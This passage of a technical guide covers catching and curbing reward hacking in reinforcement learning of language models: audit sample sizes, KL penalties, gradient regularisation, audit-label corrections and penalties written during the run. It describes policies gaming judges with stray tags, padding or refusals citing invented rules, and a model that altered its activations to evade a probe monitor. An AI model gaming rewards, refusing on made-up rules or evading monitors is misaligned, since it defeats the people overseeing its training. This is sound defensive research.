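| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the reader recognises the pattern every time. If the reader notices it only 70% of the time, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses is effectively a 1.4% pattern, and the reader needs to check 213 responses. The calculation also assumes that responses are independent, so the sample should contain one response per prompt instead of 16 responses to the same prompt.

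Reading only accepted responses can save a lot of work. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of all responses but 80% of those that contain the trick. A trick in 2% of all responses then appears in 8% of the accepted ones (0.02 × 0.80 / 0.20), and reading 36 randomly chosen accepted responses gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The highest-scoring responses may contain the trick even more often, but they aren't a random sample, so a developer can't use them to estimate how common it is. It makes sense to read some of the highest-scoring responses and a random sample of the accepted ones.

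A program can count a known pattern in every response using almost no compute. People are needed mainly to spot unfamiliar patterns, so reading 150 responses at every tenth checkpoint is probably a better use of their time than reading 15 at every checkpoint.

### Slowing the drift

With a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a frozen reference model, the training program maximises the average reward minus *β* times

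$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where *π* is the policy, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, and *y* is a response to prompt *x*. The penalty is zero when the two models are identical.

The KL penalty for learning a trick may be small. Suppose the reference model uses a trick in one response out of 10,000, and the policy learns to use it every time, with the same variety of wording. Each such response is then 10,000 times as likely, so the KL divergence is ln 10,000, or about 9.2. With *β* at 0.01, the penalty is 0.09, which is small if the trick raises the reward from 0 to 1. With *β* at 0.1, the penalty is 0.92 and almost cancels the gain, but a penalty that strong also holds back useful changes. The penalty is even smaller for a trick that the reference model already uses in one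 response out of 50, because ln 50 is about 3.9.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different restraint. Their idea is that a trick often depends on exact details, so a small change to the policy loses much of the reward, while the reward for a sound solution survives small changes. They therefore penalise steepness, measured by the gradient of the average reward *J* with respect to the policy's weights *θ*:

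$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \gamma \, \lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

At each update, the program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again from the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows which way the reward gets steeper, and the update steers away from that direction. In one set-up, this increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Writing the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took about 1% longer.

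They tested the method on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the correct answer and the policy's response, and scored the response from 1 to 5. Without any restraint, the smaller policy learned to get high scores by using excessive brackets and new HTML tags. The table shows accuracy on the test problems.

| Source of reward | Restraint | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
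|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge | None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge | KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge | Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule that checks the answer | None | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Rule that checks the answer | Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularisation did best with both policies, but even then the judge-trained policies did much worse than those trained with a rule. The KL penalty made a large difference only for the 1.5B policy. For the 0.5B policy, the penalty's 3.5-point lead is about as large as the variation between the three unrestrained runs.

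### Why the KL penalty helped in one study and not in another

Liu and colleagues found that KL penalties of four strengths did not prevent reward hacking. This conflicts less than it seems to with Ackermann and colleagues' results, because the penalty only partly worked in their experiments. With a KL penalty, the 1.5B policy scored 72.4% when a rule gave the reward but only 55.5% when the judge did. Liu and colleagues looked for a decline over runs of up to 1,200 steps, so they would have counted a penalty that only delayed the decline as a failure.

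The tasks also differ. A policy that solves grade-school problems can earn nearly full marks honestly from a judge that has the correct answer. It then has less to gain from a trick, so a modest penalty may be enough to prevent one. On open-ended requests, a small model may be unable to reach the top score honestly.

A third possibility is that the KL penalty discouraged some tricks more than others. Chat models rarely fill mathematical solutions with stray tags, so the penalty for doing so should be large, whereas fluent padding or a polite refusal is close to what such models already write. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues don't describe the responses from their KL runs. Training the 1.5B policy for longer with the KL penalty, and counting its tags throughout, would help to show whether the penalty prevents the trick or only postpones it.

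Gradient regularisation has a similar weakness. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it may favour a wrong answer whose reward is not steep. A refusal that cites an invented rule could be such an answer if it works in many wordings and after any request. They also found that, without regularisation, the size of the gradient rose as hacking began. Training programs usually compute this number already, so it is easy to record, but it could stay low when a model learns this kind of trick.

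*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a more general reason for caution about restraints that use only the policy and the judge's verdicts. If the correct and incorrect responses that the judge accepts swapped places, the verdicts would stay the same, and so would the restraint's updates. A restraint that removed errors before the swap would therefore remove correct responses after it. In one of the paper's small simulations, gradient regularisation made accepted errors more common.

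### Occasional true labels

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes checking whether some of the accepted responses are really correct and using the results as labels in the update. Even a fairly small share of labels can be enough if each error found is given more weight.

If a developer audits a random quarter of accepted responses and sets the reward to 0 for each error found, a trick that always gets past the judge still receives 0.75 on average, more than an honest failure. The researchers instead multiply the penalty for each discovered error by one over the audit rate, here four. An audited error then receives 1 − 4 = −3 and an unaudited one receives 1, which averages to zero (0.25 × −3 + 0.75 × 1). Their full method also removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate, to avoid suppressing correct responses along with the errors.

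The test used a deliberately simple task. A 0.5-billion-parameter model had to convert six digits into twelve using a table of rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. The results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Accepted | Correct | Labels used per run |
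|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | None |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | None |
| Correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

A simpler version that kept the whole correction ended slightly higher, at 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter as much. The full method improved faster, reaching 85.0% after five rounds on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the simpler version. A developer could reasonably start with the simpler version.

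The experiment shows that the idea works, but each run had only 320 responses. If a larger run produces 512 responses per step and the judge accepts half, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses takes 64 labels per step, or 64,000 over 1,000 steps. An answer key can supply that many labels, but people can't. The lowest audit rate was an eighth in the paper's simulations and a quarter with the language model. At a 1% audit rate, each error found would count 100 times, so a few unlucky draws could dominate an update.

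The auditor also has to choose responses at random. If people check only suspicious responses, or only problems that have an answer key, they don't directly correct errors elsewhere. A developer with few labels may do better to use them for monitoring, since 149 are enough to find a pattern that appears in 2% of responses.

### Penalties written during the run

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, needs no true labels. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one penalty at a time, described in a sentence or two, and only for a habit it finds in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new response against the active penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled responses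 trigger it. GLM 5.2 runs in the background, so it doesn't delay training.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each task, with and without the penalties, and scored it on public benchmarks.

| Task and scale | Reward model alone, best and late | With penalties, best and late |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, 1 to 6 | 3.69, 3.39 | 3.92, 3.84 |
| Creative writing, 0 to 100 | 58.9, 56.0 | 62.1, 60.8 |

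The late scores, averaged over steps 150 to 200, are higher with penalties than the best scores without penalties, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would not have done as well. GLM 5.2 also graded the benchmarks, which might have favoured its own penalties, but two other models regraded the counselling conversations and found gains at least as large.

It is less clear that the gains come from responding to faults as they appear. The penalties also contain a capable model's advice on good writing, which could explain the gains. The researchers don't compare them with a fixed set of penalties written before training, which would be simpler to run.

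The method can act only after a habit has become visible. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as they had without penalties until a penalty explicitly covered them. The judge model that applies the penalties also reads the policy's text, so a policy could learn to mislead it too. A fixed penalty of 0.5 has the same weakness as a partial deduction for bad formatting, but the weakness is milder here because Baldo and colleagues omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

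Feeding a monitor's output into training can also make the monitor stop working. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares two ways of doing this. Its monitors include a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. When the researchers used the probe to adjust the reward, hacking stayed low in all three runs, and the probe still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of hacking responses. When they instead added a penalty directly to the training loss, hacking was harder to control, and by step 720 the monitors flagged none of those responses. The direct penalty probably taught the model to change its activations instead of its behaviour. Whichever method a developer uses, at least one checker should stay out of training.

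### What to do when the alarm goes off

Experiments support two of the six steps below: repairing the judge or its input, and auditing again. The other four are sound practice, but nobody appears to have tested them against an alternative.

1. Stop updating the policy. Save the weights, the optimiser's state, the responses and the verdicts. More training would reinforce the trick.
2. Find the first affected checkpoint. Wang and colleagues, who built known biases into a reward, designed a software agent that compares early and late checkpoints and then narrows the interval. With 24 saved checkpoints, halving the interval each time takes about five comparisons, or some 750 responses at 150 each, instead of 3,600. This works only if the pattern persists once it has appeared. One trick can replace another, so the developer should search for each pattern separately.
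3. Identify the pattern. Compare rewarded responses from before and after the onset, then use deletion tests to find out which text changes the verdict. The most conspicuous oddity may have spread only because it appeared alongside the real cause.
4. Repair the input or the judge. Restrict the input if a fixed rule can exclude the text, as the one-answer rule did in *ScalePRM*. If the text belongs in the response, the judge itself has to change. Regrade ordinary responses as well, to make sure that the repair doesn't reject good ones.
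5. Audit again, as before training, using the checkpoint from which the run will resume. Blocking one pattern can let another take over, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' runs. Retraining the grader can have the same result. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 examples of discovered habits to their reward model's training data, and a new policy exploited the retrained model through mostly different habits.
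6. Resume from before the fault. The last checkpoint before the alarm may be too late, because the winning patterns in Lyu and colleagues' main runs had already earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they met the criterion for exploitation. A safer choice is the latest checkpoint where the pattern is no more common than in the starting model.

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint may not always be necessary. Audit labels and written penalties both made bad habits less common without a restart, in policies that still produced some responses free of those habits. But if nearly every response contains the trick, a repaired judge will reject whole groups of responses, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Restarting avoids this.

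The resumed run needs the same monitoring as the first. Deng and colleagues found that the onset of hacking depends partly on chance, so a run that gets past the step where the first one failed may have done so only by chance.
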